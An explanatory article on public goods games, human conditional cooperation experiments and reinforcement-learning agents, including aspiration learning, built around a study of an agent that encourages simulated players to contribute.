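# Learning agents that nudge others toward conditional cooperation

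## The public goods game and agents that learn from reward

Conditional cooperation is the habit of contributing to something shared when others contribute and holding back when they don't. The habit is common, and it can protect a shared resource or damage it. The same people may look after a fishery together or overfish it together, depending on what each sees the others doing. Researchers have recently built computer programs that try to use this habit to raise a group's contributions. Some programs stay outside the group and arrange who interacts with whom, while others join as ordinary members. In *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024) trained a program that joins the group. It plays a repeated game with three simulated conditional cooperators and influences them only through what it contributes.

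The game comes from experimental economics and the training method from machine learning. Neither is complicated in outline.

### Four players and a common pool

A public goods game is a game in which players put tokens in a common pool, the pool grows by a fixed factor, and everyone takes an equal share of it. In Kulkarni and Brunswicker's version there are four players, and each receives one token at the start of every round. A player can put in the whole token, any fraction of it or nothing, and keeps the rest. The pool then grows by a factor of 1.6, called the multiplier, and the four players split it equally, including anyone who put in nothing. A quarter of 1.6 is 0.4, so a player's payoff for the round is

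payoff = 1 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributed

where the total includes the player's own contribution.

If all four players give everything, the pool of 4 becomes 6.4 and each receives 1.6. If nobody gives, each keeps 1. If three give everything and the fourth keeps its token, the pool of 3 becomes 4.8 and each player receives 1.2. The fourth also still has its token, for a payoff of 2.2. A player who contributes nothing whatever the others do is called a free rider, and a free rider among three givers earns more than anyone does when all four give.

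| Other players who give their whole token | Payoff for giving | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

In every row, keeping the token earns 0.6 more than giving it, because a token returns only 0.4 to the player who gives it. It also brings 0.4 to each of the other three players, or 1.2 in total, so giving it leaves the group 0.6 better off. In a single round, a player who cares only about its own payoff should therefore give nothing, whatever the others do.

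The outcome where nobody gives is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The four players end up with 4 tokens in total, although they could have had 6.4. This is a social dilemma, a situation where the choices that are best for each person lead to a result that is worse for everyone. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which is the two-player version of the public goods game in which each player gives either everything or nothing.

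The multiplier determines whether the game poses a dilemma. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) describe the full range in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*. If the multiplier is below 1, the pool shrinks and nobody has any reason to contribute. If it is above the number of players, contributors get back more than they put in, so even a selfish player gives. The dilemma arises between these values. With four players, a multiplier of 1.6 is well toward the low end of that range, where contributors lose more of what they give.

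### What repetition changes

Kulkarni and Brunswicker's players meet for 25 rounds, so a player who gives nothing in one round could lose others' contributions in later rounds. In theory, whether this risk matters to a selfish player depends on how the game ends. If everyone knows that round 25 is the last, a selfish player gives nothing in that round because there are no later contributions to protect. Players expect this, and nothing they do in round 24 can change it, so a selfish player gives nothing then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

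An uncertain ending breaks this chain of reasoning. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* (Anderson, Hicks and Turscak, 2024) works through a case in which all players give until somebody holds back, after which nobody gives again. In the game above, a player who holds back earns 2.2 instead of 1.6, a one-time gain of 0.6. The player then loses 0.6 in every later round by earning 1 instead of 1.6. So giving is worth it if the player can expect at least one more round on average, which is true if the chance of another round is at least one half after every round.

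That makes full contribution possible, but not necessarily likely. A group in which everyone keeps everything forever is also in equilibrium, and so are many groups in between. By a result known as the folk theorem, nearly any payoffs can hold in a long enough game, provided no player gets less than it could secure alone. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, conclude that the theory can't be used to predict which of these outcomes a group will reach.

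Real people don't follow the backward argument closely. Anderson and colleagues put 180 students into groups of four, with five tokens per player per round and a return of 0.5 on each token. The students began by giving about half of their tokens, whether or not they knew when the game would end. In groups that knew the game would stop after 11 rounds, average contributions eventually fell to about half a token. In groups where a die roll after every round gave a five-in-six chance of continuing, late contributions were close to their starting level. Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games*, also found a sharper drop in the last round when players knew it was the last, but no consistent difference in how much people gave overall. A known ending clearly lowers contributions near the end, but the theory's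 prediction that people will give nothing in the early rounds is wrong.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more total reward over a whole game, not just in the next step. The agent isn't shown the right moves, so it has to try different actions, including some that look bad at first, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more probable.

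In a public goods game, the observation might be what everyone gave in the last round, and the action is how much to give in this one. The designer chooses the reward, which could be the agent's own payoff or the total that the other players contribute. An agent trained on its own payoff is "selfish" in the technical sense that nothing else counts in its training. The same learning algorithm may produce completely different behavior under the two rewards.

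Agents are usually trained in simulation because they need far more rounds of practice than any group of people would sit through. An agent learns what works on its simulated partners, so if real people respond differently, a policy that scored well in training may fail to help them or may harm them.

Kulkarni and Brunswicker used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and adjusting the policy toward actions that turned out better than expected. Within each update, it removes the incentive to make any action much more or less probable than before, because a large change based on a single batch can ruin a working policy.

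The limit matters in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With the limit set at a 20% change in an action's probability, the average score was 0.82. With no limit, it was −0.39, worse than acting at random, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Kulkarni and Brunswicker used a 30% limit, which scored 0.70 on the robotics tasks. Those tasks differ from public goods games, so the scores are weak evidence about which limit would have suited their agent.

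### When everyone is learning at once

Learning from reward is simplest when there is one learner. Its environment may be random, but the probabilities stay fixed, so the same action in the same situation leads to the same range of results tomorrow as today. This stops being true when there is a second learner. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a 2025 paper on agents that respond to one another's policies, describes how an agent's expected reward can change even while its own policy stays the same, because the other agents have updated theirs. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, and it means that the usual mathematical guarantees that a single learner will settle on a good policy no longer apply.

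The payoff formula shows how it looks from inside the game. Separate a player's own contribution from everybody else's, and the payoff becomes

payoff = 1 − 0.6 × own contribution + 0.4 × total from the others

The player's own choice can change its payoff by at most 0.6, while the choices of the other three can change it by as much as 1.2. If an agent tries giving more when the others happen to give less, its payoff will fall by more than its own giving explains, and it may overestimate how much giving reduces its payoff.

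If an agent averages over enough rounds to see through the noise, the group does worse, because giving always lowers the agent's own reward within a round. An independent learner, which adjusts its policy to its own rewards and treats the other players as part of the environment, therefore tends to drift toward giving nothing. If all four players learn this way, they all drift toward giving nothing. In *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024) attribute mutual defection, in which everyone refuses to cooperate, both to the structure of the rewards and to naive learners reacting to what others do without considering how those others are learning.

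The drift is fairly reliable, but there are exceptions. Orzan and colleagues trained a pool of ten agents that met in pairs to play a public goods game with various multipliers. Agents using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, stored their estimates in a table. At a multiplier of 1.5, they quickly converged on giving nothing. When the researchers replaced the table with a small neural network and trained it across a continuous range of multipliers from 0.5 to 3.5, the agents cooperated 78% of the time at 1.5.

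The agents in that experiment observed only the multiplier, so they could not respond to what their partner had just done, and their cooperation is not evidence that they discovered the benefits of trust. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the method may have failed to find the equilibrium, or that agents may have carried over habits of giving from high multipliers, where giving increases an agent's own reward, to the game where it doesn't. When they made the agents' observations of the multiplier less precise, cooperation at a multiplier of 1.5 fell to 16%. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, a 2020 analysis of large populations of learners, also found only a partial shift to defection. Its Q-learning agents settled at a probability of about 0.7 of giving nothing in a public goods game, even though universal defection was the only equilibrium.

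Wolfe and Plotkin found a more interesting exception with learners that could respond to each other. They simulated 2,500 players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player had one chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected, and it kept shifting both in whatever direction most improved its own payoff against the whole population. When all the players learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting. When their speeds varied, they ended up at generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and forgives some defections, even though each player was still pursuing only its own payoff.

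The slow learners caused the difference. In both versions forgiveness collapsed early, but where learning speeds varied, the slow learners were still returning cooperation with cooperation after the collapse, so the others could gain by cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin derive the exact condition, which depends on the gap between a partner's chance of cooperating after you cooperate and its chance after you defect. If the gap is larger than the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the partner, cooperating more raises your own payoff, and if it is smaller, cooperating less does.

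A rough version of that calculation works for the four-player game. A player loses a net 0.6 for each token it gives and gains 0.4 for each token someone else gives. Giving a token therefore benefits even a selfish player if it leads the other three to give more than 1.5 extra tokens in total over the rest of the game, or an average of half a token each. Free riders will never give those extra tokens, but conditional cooperators might if they respond strongly enough and enough rounds remain for the response to build.

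A common way out of mutual defection is to change what the players earn. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, a 2026 paper, describes how agents that learn independently often end up defecting unless someone modifies the rewards. An ordinary group member usually can't fine free riders or pay contributors, and controls only its own contribution. Can such an agent learn to act in a way that leads players who cooperate only if others do to start cooperating and continue?

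## Conditional cooperation in experiments with people

An agent that controls only its own contribution can raise other people's contributions only if they respond to what it gives. Economists describe this response with a contribution schedule, which lists how much a person would give for each amount the others might give on average. Conditional cooperators give more when the others give more. Free riders give nothing, and unconditional cooperators give the same large amount, whatever the others give.

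The slope of the schedule measures how strongly a person responds to what others give. Someone who matches the others' average has a slope of 1, and someone who gives half of it has a slope of 0.5. *The determinants of trust*, a study of large representative samples in six OECD countries, uses the slope to measure conditional cooperation. Most experiments instead sort people into types by whether their contributions rise reliably with the others'.

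A rising schedule shows that a person gives more when others give more, but not why. Altruism, meaning concern for how much money the others end up with, doesn't obviously produce one. In the four-player game, each token a player contributes brings the other three 1.2 in total whether they have given everything or nothing, so an altruist has about the same reason to give in both cases. In a repeated game, a selfish player may match the others just to keep them giving. This strategic reciprocity should stop in the last round. A conformist copies the others because they are doing it, even if copying helps nobody. Conformists and conditional cooperators can behave identically in the ordinary public goods game, so a different game is needed to tell them apart.

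Unconditional cooperators are easier to identify because they give more than they expect others to give. In *Neural traits characterize unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators, and noncooperators in group-based cooperation*, the 26 most generous participants gave on average 5.6 units more than they thought the others would, so they can't simply have been matching expected contributions.

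### The strategy method

Watching people play a repeated game is a poor way to learn their schedules. A player who gives less in round 6 may be responding to what the others gave in round 5, or may have worked out that giving costs money. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, avoided this problem by asking people for their whole schedule in a game they would play only once. They adapted the economist Reinhard Selten's strategy method, in which people state in advance what they would do in every situation that might come up.

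The game had four players with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pool returned 0.4 to each player, the same return as in Kulkarni and Brunswicker's model. Participants first had to answer ten questions about the payoffs, and all of them eventually got all ten right. Then they made two decisions without knowing what anyone else had chosen. For one, they picked a number of tokens to contribute. For the other, they filled in a table with how much they would give for each whole-number average, from 0 to 20, that the other three might give.

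People have little reason to answer hypothetical questions carefully, so the researchers made every row of the table one that could affect earnings. After everyone had finished, a participant rolled a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That person's contribution was taken from their table, and the other three contributed the single number they had each chosen. Suppose those three had put in 4, 6 and 8 tokens. Their average is 6, so the researchers would look up row 6 in the fourth person's table. If it contained a 5, the pool would get 23 tokens, every member would receive 9.2 from it, and the fourth person would finish with 15 + 9.2 = 24.2. If it contained a 0, the fourth person would finish with 27.2.

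Any row could be the one that counts, so people who want only money should write 0 in all 21. Since there were no later rounds, nobody could gain by building a reputation or encouraging the others. So a rising table can't reflect strategic reciprocity, at least if the person filling it in understands the game.

The participants were 44 University of Zurich students who weren't studying economics. Half were conditional cooperators. Thirteen, or about 30%, wrote 0 in every row. Six had hump-shaped tables, in which their contributions rose until the others gave about 10 tokens and then fell. Of the last three, one offered a single token whatever the others did, and two filled in tables with no clear pattern. None were unconditional cooperators, who would write a high amount in every row.

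Most of the conditional cooperators contributed somewhat less than the others' average. Only four matched it exactly in every row, and 11.9% of the entries in conditional cooperators' tables were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a self-serving bias. It looks minor in a single round but matters a great deal when the game repeats.

### Replications

The sample of 44 Swiss students was small, but the main result has held up well. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2009 study in Russia by Benedikt Herrmann and Christian Thöni. They found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different breakdown of the other participants, and the atlas records the outcome as mixed. Thöni and Stefan Volk later pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common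 pattern, free riding was frequent, and people who gave a substantial amount regardless of the others were very rare. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and two co-authors, gives the average share of conditional cooperators in that review as 62%. Burton-Chellew and his co-authors accept the numbers but dispute their interpretation.

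The label "conditional cooperator" covers people who behave quite differently. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, describe their earlier reanalysis of 551 tables from previous studies. These included 397 different tables, 381 of which were each filled in by only one person. Only two tables were at all popular, one with zeros in every row and one that matched the others' contributions exactly. When the researchers grouped similar tables, 38.8% of people were strong conditional cooperators, who matched the others almost one for one. Weak conditional cooperators, who gave roughly half of what the others gave, formed a separate group.

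The table below gives the share of each type when people believed they were playing with other people. The criteria for each type differ slightly between studies, and the largest study also varied how it presented the tables to participants.

| Experiment | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50% | 30% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter | 140 | 55% | 23% |
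| Fallucchi and colleagues | 148 | 53% | 22% |
| *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* | 845 | 76% | 10% |

### Why contributions decline

Contributions usually fall as a game goes on, even if most people are willing to cooperate when others do. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, traced this to the small amounts that conditional cooperators hold back. Their 140 participants filled in the tables and also played ten ordinary rounds, guessing in each round what the others would give. The researchers reshuffled the groups every round. Contributions fell in all six sessions.

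The averaged tables came close to a straight line:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

Imagine four identical players who follow this line, and suppose each expects the others to repeat what they gave in the last round. They start at 8 tokens, which was the real average in the first round. In round 2 each gives 0.956 + 0.425 × 8, or about 4.4. The players then respond to 4.4 in the same way, and contributions continue like this:

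| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per player | 8.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Contributions level off at about 1.7 tokens, although none of these players is a free rider and none has changed their mind. The average drops because every player wants to give a bit less than the others at each step, which they can't all do at once. Players who matched the others exactly would have stayed at 8 tokens.

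Real contributions fell more slowly than this, partly because people revise their expectations gradually. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated that participants put a weight of about 0.57 on what they had previously expected and about 0.42 on what they had just seen. Someone who expected 10 tokens and saw 6 would next expect a little over 8. Participants also gave more than their own tables implied, but less than an exact match. A simulation with both features followed the real averages closely.

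The researchers then changed one part of the simulation at a time. When simulated players formed expectations as real participants did but gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions hardly changed, so growing pessimism wasn't enough to cause the decline. When every player used the average table instead of their own, contributions fell almost as before, except in the final rounds. Free riders speed up the collapse, but contributions will fall most of the way without them if well-meaning people each give a little less than they expect from others.

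This explanation predicts the average well, but it is less good at predicting individuals. The correlation between how steeply a person's table rose and how strongly their contributions followed their expectations in the ten rounds was only 0.39. Participants also learned their group's total after every round and could work out their earnings from it, so contributions would also have fallen if people were gradually discovering that giving loses money.

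### People who cooperate with computers

One way to test whether fairness explains conditional cooperation is to have people play with computers. The computers keep no money, so fairness gives participants no reason to contribute, and those who understand the game should contribute nothing. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found that people divided into the same types when playing with computers as when playing with people. Those who misunderstood how to earn the most also tended to cooperate more. Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler had found a similar result in an earlier experiment. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about 50% of participants were conditional cooperators in both experiments, the same share that Fischbacher and colleagues found when people played with each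 other.

Those two experiments were small, with 40 and 72 participants, and neither had the same people fill in tables for both kinds of partner. Burton-Chellew and his co-authors fixed both problems in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*. Each of their 845 participants filled in one table for a group of humans and another for a group of computers that would contribute at random. To reach the computer game, participants had to click a button confirming they understood that they were grouped only with the computer.

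Surprisingly, participants offered almost as much to computers as to humans, averaging 6.0 tokens across all the rows compared with 6.8. With humans, 76% were conditional cooperators, and with computers 69% were. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with people and gave computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should. Changing the layout didn't help much either. When the researchers filled every row with a 0 in advance, 70% of participants still changed the zeros to give money to a computer.

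The 7% figure uses a strict test, since it counts only participants who gave computers nothing in all 21 rows, and just 140 people did that. Of those 140, 61 were conditional cooperators with humans and 73 were free riders. So about 44% of the participants who showed most clearly that they knew giving to a computer was a waste still gave conditionally to people. This group is too small and unusual to show that most people in these experiments are fair-minded, but it does suggest that a fair number of people cooperate conditionally even when they understand the game well.

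Giving to computers might also be a habit from dealing with people. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, people playing a prisoner's dilemma treated a computer much like a human opponent, but defected noticeably more against a roulette. But those participants had no information about how the computer chose, while Burton-Chellew's knew that theirs chose at random. He and his co-authors also point out that if people can wrongly apply their habits to a computer, they can do the same with anonymous strangers in a laboratory, in which case the tables still don't show what people want.

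### Learning from payoffs

Confusion could also explain the decline. People may give at first because they think it might pay, then give less as they see that it doesn't. Burton-Chellew calls them confused learners, and the process payoff-based learning. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tested the idea by controlling what people found out after each round. They put 616 participants into groups of four for nine rounds. Depending on the group, participants saw only what its members had contributed, only their own earnings, both, or neither.

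Contributions fell by 1.9 percentage points per round in the groups that saw only contributions, and by 3.6 points in those that saw only earnings. If people cut back because others disappoint them, the decline should have been faster in the groups that saw contributions. Showing earnings alongside contributions made the decline 1.5 points per round faster than showing contributions alone. This comparison is more telling because anybody who understands the game can calculate their earnings from the contributions, so showing the earnings as well adds no new information. Participants who had seen their earnings also improved the most when they later played another round with computers, where the best choice was to give nothing.

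Participants' answers to direct questions supported the same conclusion. Only 25% knew that the most profitable contribution in a single round doesn't depend on what the others give. When asked about their motives when playing with humans, 54% chose making as much money as possible, 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes, and 12% chose helping the group at their own expense.

This is good evidence that payoffs matter, and weaker evidence that other people's contributions don't. Contributions fell a little faster in groups whose members saw each other's contributions than in groups given no information. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the comparison included only 21 groups with no information. Burton-Chellew and West's *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* reaches the same overall conclusion from data on 237 published games. But Bayer, Renner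 and Sausgruber's *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with a version that gave players limited information, and found that simple learning couldn't reproduce the patterns that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators. It concludes that confusion and learning are only part of the explanation.

### People who match only when it helps

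Fallucchi and colleagues tested for confusion differently, by changing the game so that mindless matching would be a visible mistake. Their 148 participants filled in tables for the ordinary game and three new ones. In the new games, a player earns more by giving the first few tokens than by keeping them, so even a selfish player should give some. In the simplest, a selfish player always does best by giving 7 tokens, and giving fewer leaves the player and everyone else worse off.

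When the others give 2 tokens on average, a conformist gives 2, and so does anyone who matches out of confusion. The typical strong conditional cooperator gave 7 in that case, but matched the others one for one when they gave more than 7.

The evidence is even stronger in another of the games, where the best amount for a selfish player falls from 9 tokens to 4 as the others give more. The typical strong conditional cooperator lowered their contribution in the same way while the others gave little, then started matching the others once matching helped the group. It's hard to see how somebody could choose this way without understanding the payoffs. Only four of the 148 participants consistently made choices that hurt everybody, and two of those four were strong conditional cooperators.

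Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that these people are following a social norm, an idea they express as a cost for giving less than the others. The cost grows with the square of the shortfall:

cost = ρ × (others' average − own contribution)²

The number ρ measures how much a person minds giving less than the others. In the ordinary game, giving one token less than the others earns the person 0.6 more but reduces their satisfaction by ρ, so anyone with a ρ above about 0.6 will match the others exactly. There is no penalty for giving more than the others, so when the others give very little, the person does whatever earns the most.

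Other motives explain the results less well. A dislike of unequal earnings could produce matching at every level, but only if it were much stronger than in other experiments. Even then, it wouldn't produce the switch. If people gave because giving feels good, it would have to start feeling good at exactly 7 tokens.

The result applies to the strong conditional cooperators, who made up 27% of the sample. Another 22% were weak conditional cooperators, and in two of the three new games their tables were statistically indistinguishable from those of people maximizing their own earnings. Fallucchi and colleagues also labeled every token on the screen with what it would earn, and for whom. When strong conditional cooperators had to choose a single number for the ordinary game, they put in an average of 6.1 tokens, compared with 10.2 in earlier experiments without the labels. Confusion may well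 have inflated those earlier contributions, even among people who care about matching.

### Explaining the game better

If people cooperate because they are confused about the game, clearer instructions should reduce cooperation. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, gave about half of their 93 participants an extra paragraph of instructions. It explained that giving nothing earns a person the most whatever the others do, that the group earns the most when everybody gives everything, and that people who give more than the others end up with less. Of those who read it, 67% were conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of those who didn't. Over ten rounds, the informed participants gave an average of 7.5 of their 20 tokens and the others gave 9.1, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

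The experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect. Granulo and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect a difference over ten rounds only if it was at least about 3.4 tokens, or 1.6 after adjusting for expectations and other factors. The extra paragraph also didn't clearly improve people's understanding. Those who read it got 81% of the test questions right, against 75% for the rest, and that difference wasn't significant either. Still, people who had just read that giving nothing would earn them the most gave more than a third of their tokens.

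Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained their participants more thoroughly and required them to answer every quiz question correctly before continuing. Participants then gave more to humans than to computers, and the mix of player types differed between the two. By the researchers' own measure, at most 4% of participants still misunderstood the game. The researchers suggest that people who gave to computers were mostly following social norms.

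Two groups of critics replied within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in the second experiment got a different question wrong, which Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used. Wang and colleagues had asked how much to give to earn the most if the others give 30 in total. The older question asks whether the amount that earns the most in any one round depends on what the others give. Someone who understands the game should get both right, but the older question also detects people who think their contribution can influence the others within the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they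 can't show that the training made the difference. Participants also still gave substantial amounts to computers.

In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. This is sensible advice for designing experiments, but it doesn't settle how much cooperation in existing experiments came from confusion. A person can know that giving nothing is best when the others give 30 and still believe that the best choice depends on what the others give. Someone thinking about later rounds might have given that answer to the older question. Burton-Chellew and Guérin ruled out this explanation by asking about a game "played for one round only", and three-quarters of their participants still failed to answer correctly.

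### What a leader could achieve

If the schedules reflect what people really want, an agent that gives all 20 of its tokens every round can more than triple what the others in its group contribute. Three people who follow Fischbacher and Gächter's average schedule would settle at about 5.3 tokens each in a group with this agent, because the average they respond to includes its 20. With an ordinary fourth member, they would settle at 1.7 each. But the agent gives about 18 tokens per round more than an ordinary member would, and the other three together give only about 11 more in response.

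An agent trained on its own payoff loses by giving here, because each token it gives has to bring in at least 1.5 extra tokens from the others and brings in only about 0.6. By the same calculation, leading raises its payoff in the long run only if the others' schedules have a slope above 0.75. Strong conditional cooperators have slopes well above that, but most groups contain only one or two of them. These losses don't matter to an agent trained to maximize what the others contribute.

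The tables may understate how much people would respond. In Fischbacher and Gächter's ten ordinary rounds, a person with the average schedule gave about 0.77 tokens more for each extra token they expected from the others, close to the break-even point. That number could be too high, since people who plan to give a lot may also report expecting a lot. *When cooperation begets cooperation*, a 2015 review, describes an experiment by Mark Weber and Keith Murnighan in which groups with a consistent contributor gave more, and gave more often.

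If strong conditional cooperators are following a norm, the agent's giving also has to make sense to them. They matched when matching left the group better off and stopped when it didn't, so an agent that leads people toward something that doesn't help the group should lose the followers it depends on most.

The outlook is worse if people cooperate because they are confused. Some would follow a generous agent at first, believing that the best contribution depends on what the others give, but they would stop as they learned from their earnings that it doesn't. Steady giving by the agent wouldn't slow this learning much, because it raises everyone's earnings by the same amount whether they give or not. The agent would have to make giving profitable by contributing more after the others contribute more. To cover what giving costs them, it would have to add 1.5 tokens for every token that someone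 else gives. With 20 tokens, it could do that for only the first 13 of the 60 tokens that the other three have between them.

Learners that repeat actions that earned a high enough payoff and avoid those that didn't can look like conditional cooperators without any preference for fairness. Kulkarni and Brunswicker built their three simulated players this way.

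## How aspiration learning produces conditional cooperation

This habit of repeating whatever gave a high enough payoff is called aspiration learning. An aspiration learner is satisfied with any payoff at or above a fixed aspiration level, written A, and doesn't look for the most profitable contribution. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of choice satisficing. The mathematics goes back to the 1950s, when Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller described learning as a series of small changes in how likely an action is.

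In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) applied the Bush-Mosteller model to groups. Their simulated players behave much like conditional cooperators, even though each player has information only about its own contribution and earnings, not what the others contributed. The players follow no norm and have nothing like the table that people fill in under the strategy method.

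### The learning rule

Each learner has an intended contribution, p, between 0 and 1 token. Its actual contribution, a, is a random draw from a bell curve centered on p with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the draw falls below 0 or above 1, the program draws again. A learner that intends to give 0.5 will give between 0.3 and 0.7 about two-thirds of the time.

After the round, the learner compares its payoff r with its aspiration level:

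s = tanh(β(r − A))

The result, s, is called the stimulus. It is positive if the payoff was above A and negative if it was below. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and β sets how strongly the learner reacts to a given payoff. Kulkarni and Brunswicker set A to 1 and β to 0.4, so the stimulus in the four-player game ranges from −0.24 for the worst payoff to 0.45 for the best.

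The learner can give any amount, so Ezaki and colleagues added a threshold, X, to determine which action the stimulus applies to. A contribution of X or more counts as cooperation, and anything smaller counts as defection. This gives four cases. The examples use A = 1, β = 0.4 and X = 0.4, and assume that the learner gave exactly what it intended.

| Contribution | Payoff | New intended contribution | Example |
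|---|---|---|---|
| X or more | A or more | p + (1 − p)s | Gives 0.6, others give 1.5 in total: p rises from 0.60 to 0.64 |
| X or more | Below A | p + ps | Gives 0.6, others give 0.3 in total: p falls from 0.60 to 0.54 |
| Below X | A or more | p − ps | Gives 0.2, others give 1.5 in total: p falls from 0.20 to 0.16 |
| Below X | Below A | p − (1 − p)s | Gives 0.2, others give 0.15 in total: p rises from 0.20 to 0.22 |

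In both the first and third rows, the others gave 1.5 tokens, but the high giver then gives more and the low giver gives less. Both were satisfied, so each does more of what it was already doing. In the last row, a low giver that gets almost nothing back will give more next time, because giving little didn't bring a satisfactory payoff.

Kulkarni and Brunswicker print the last two formulas with p and 1 − p swapped, which could push an intended contribution below zero. This is probably a misprint, but if their program contained the same error, satisfied agents who give little would lower their intended contributions faster than in the original model.

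### The low-giving trap

With A = 1, a learner is satisfied if its payoff is at least what it would have had by keeping its token in a group where nobody gave. Its payoff is 1 − 0.6a + 0.4S, where S is the total from the other three players. Setting this to at least 1 gives

S ≥ 1.5a

So a learner that gives its whole token is satisfied only if the other three players give at least 1.5 tokens in total, or half a token each on average. A learner that gives 0.4 tokens needs only 0.6 from the other three combined. If one partner gives its full token and the other two give nothing, a learner is satisfied as long as it gives no more than two-thirds of a token.

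A learner that gives nothing is never dissatisfied, because its payoff can't fall below 1 whatever the others do. Every token the others contribute reinforces its choice to give nothing. If its intended contribution reaches 0 and there is no randomness, it stays at 0 forever.

The threshold determines which groups end up in this position. Suppose four identical learners always give exactly what they intend. For each learner, the other three together give three times what it gives, which is twice what it needs from them to be satisfied. All four are therefore satisfied at any level of giving, and the outcome depends only on which side of X they start on.

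| Round | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group starting at 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Group starting at 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

A difference of a tenth of a token in the first round grows to nearly a whole token by the last. The learning rule includes no preference for fairness, and both groups receive payoffs that meet their aspirations.

Random draws can move a learner away from giving nothing. A learner that intends to give nothing still gives about 0.16 tokens on average, because the program discards negative draws, and about one draw in 22 is above 0.4. If the learner draws 0.45 in a round where the others give 1.5 tokens, it earns 1.33, and its intended contribution rises from 0 to 0.13. Its chance of another draw above 0.4 is then about one in eight. But if it draws 0.1 in the next round and the others are just as generous, its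 intended contribution falls to 0.10. The learner needs several lucky rounds close together to escape, and it has few chances to get them in a game of 25 rounds.

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, developed the general theory for two players. They call an outcome a self-reinforcing equilibrium if it gives both players more than they aspire to and neither ever leaves it. The closer the players get to such an outcome, the more likely they are to move closer still. In one of their examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and both players have an aspiration level of 2, and only mutual cooperation qualifies. If the players aspired to less than 1, mutual defection would qualify as well. They also found that small random mistakes can change the dynamics greatly.

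The four-player game works similarly. The trap exists because the payoff learners get when nobody gives is enough to meet their aspiration level, A = 1. If A were 1.1, every learner in a group where nobody gave would be slightly dissatisfied and would raise its intended contribution from 0 to 0.04 in a single round.

### Conditional behavior without a conditional rule

These learners look like conditional cooperators because a learner above the threshold gives more after a round in which the others gave a lot, and less after a round in which they gave little. Earlier rounds add to the effect. A learner whose partners have been generous for several rounds has probably been rewarded for giving several times, so high givers tend to be in generous groups. A plot of each player's contribution against what the others gave in the previous round would therefore slope upward.

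If the observer separated the players by their own moves in the previous round, there would be two different lines. This pattern, in which conditional cooperation also depends on whether the player just cooperated, is called moody conditional cooperation. Experimenters first noticed it in people who played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors on a network. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbors had cooperated. For those who had just defected, having more cooperative neighbors made little difference or slightly reduced the chance of cooperation.

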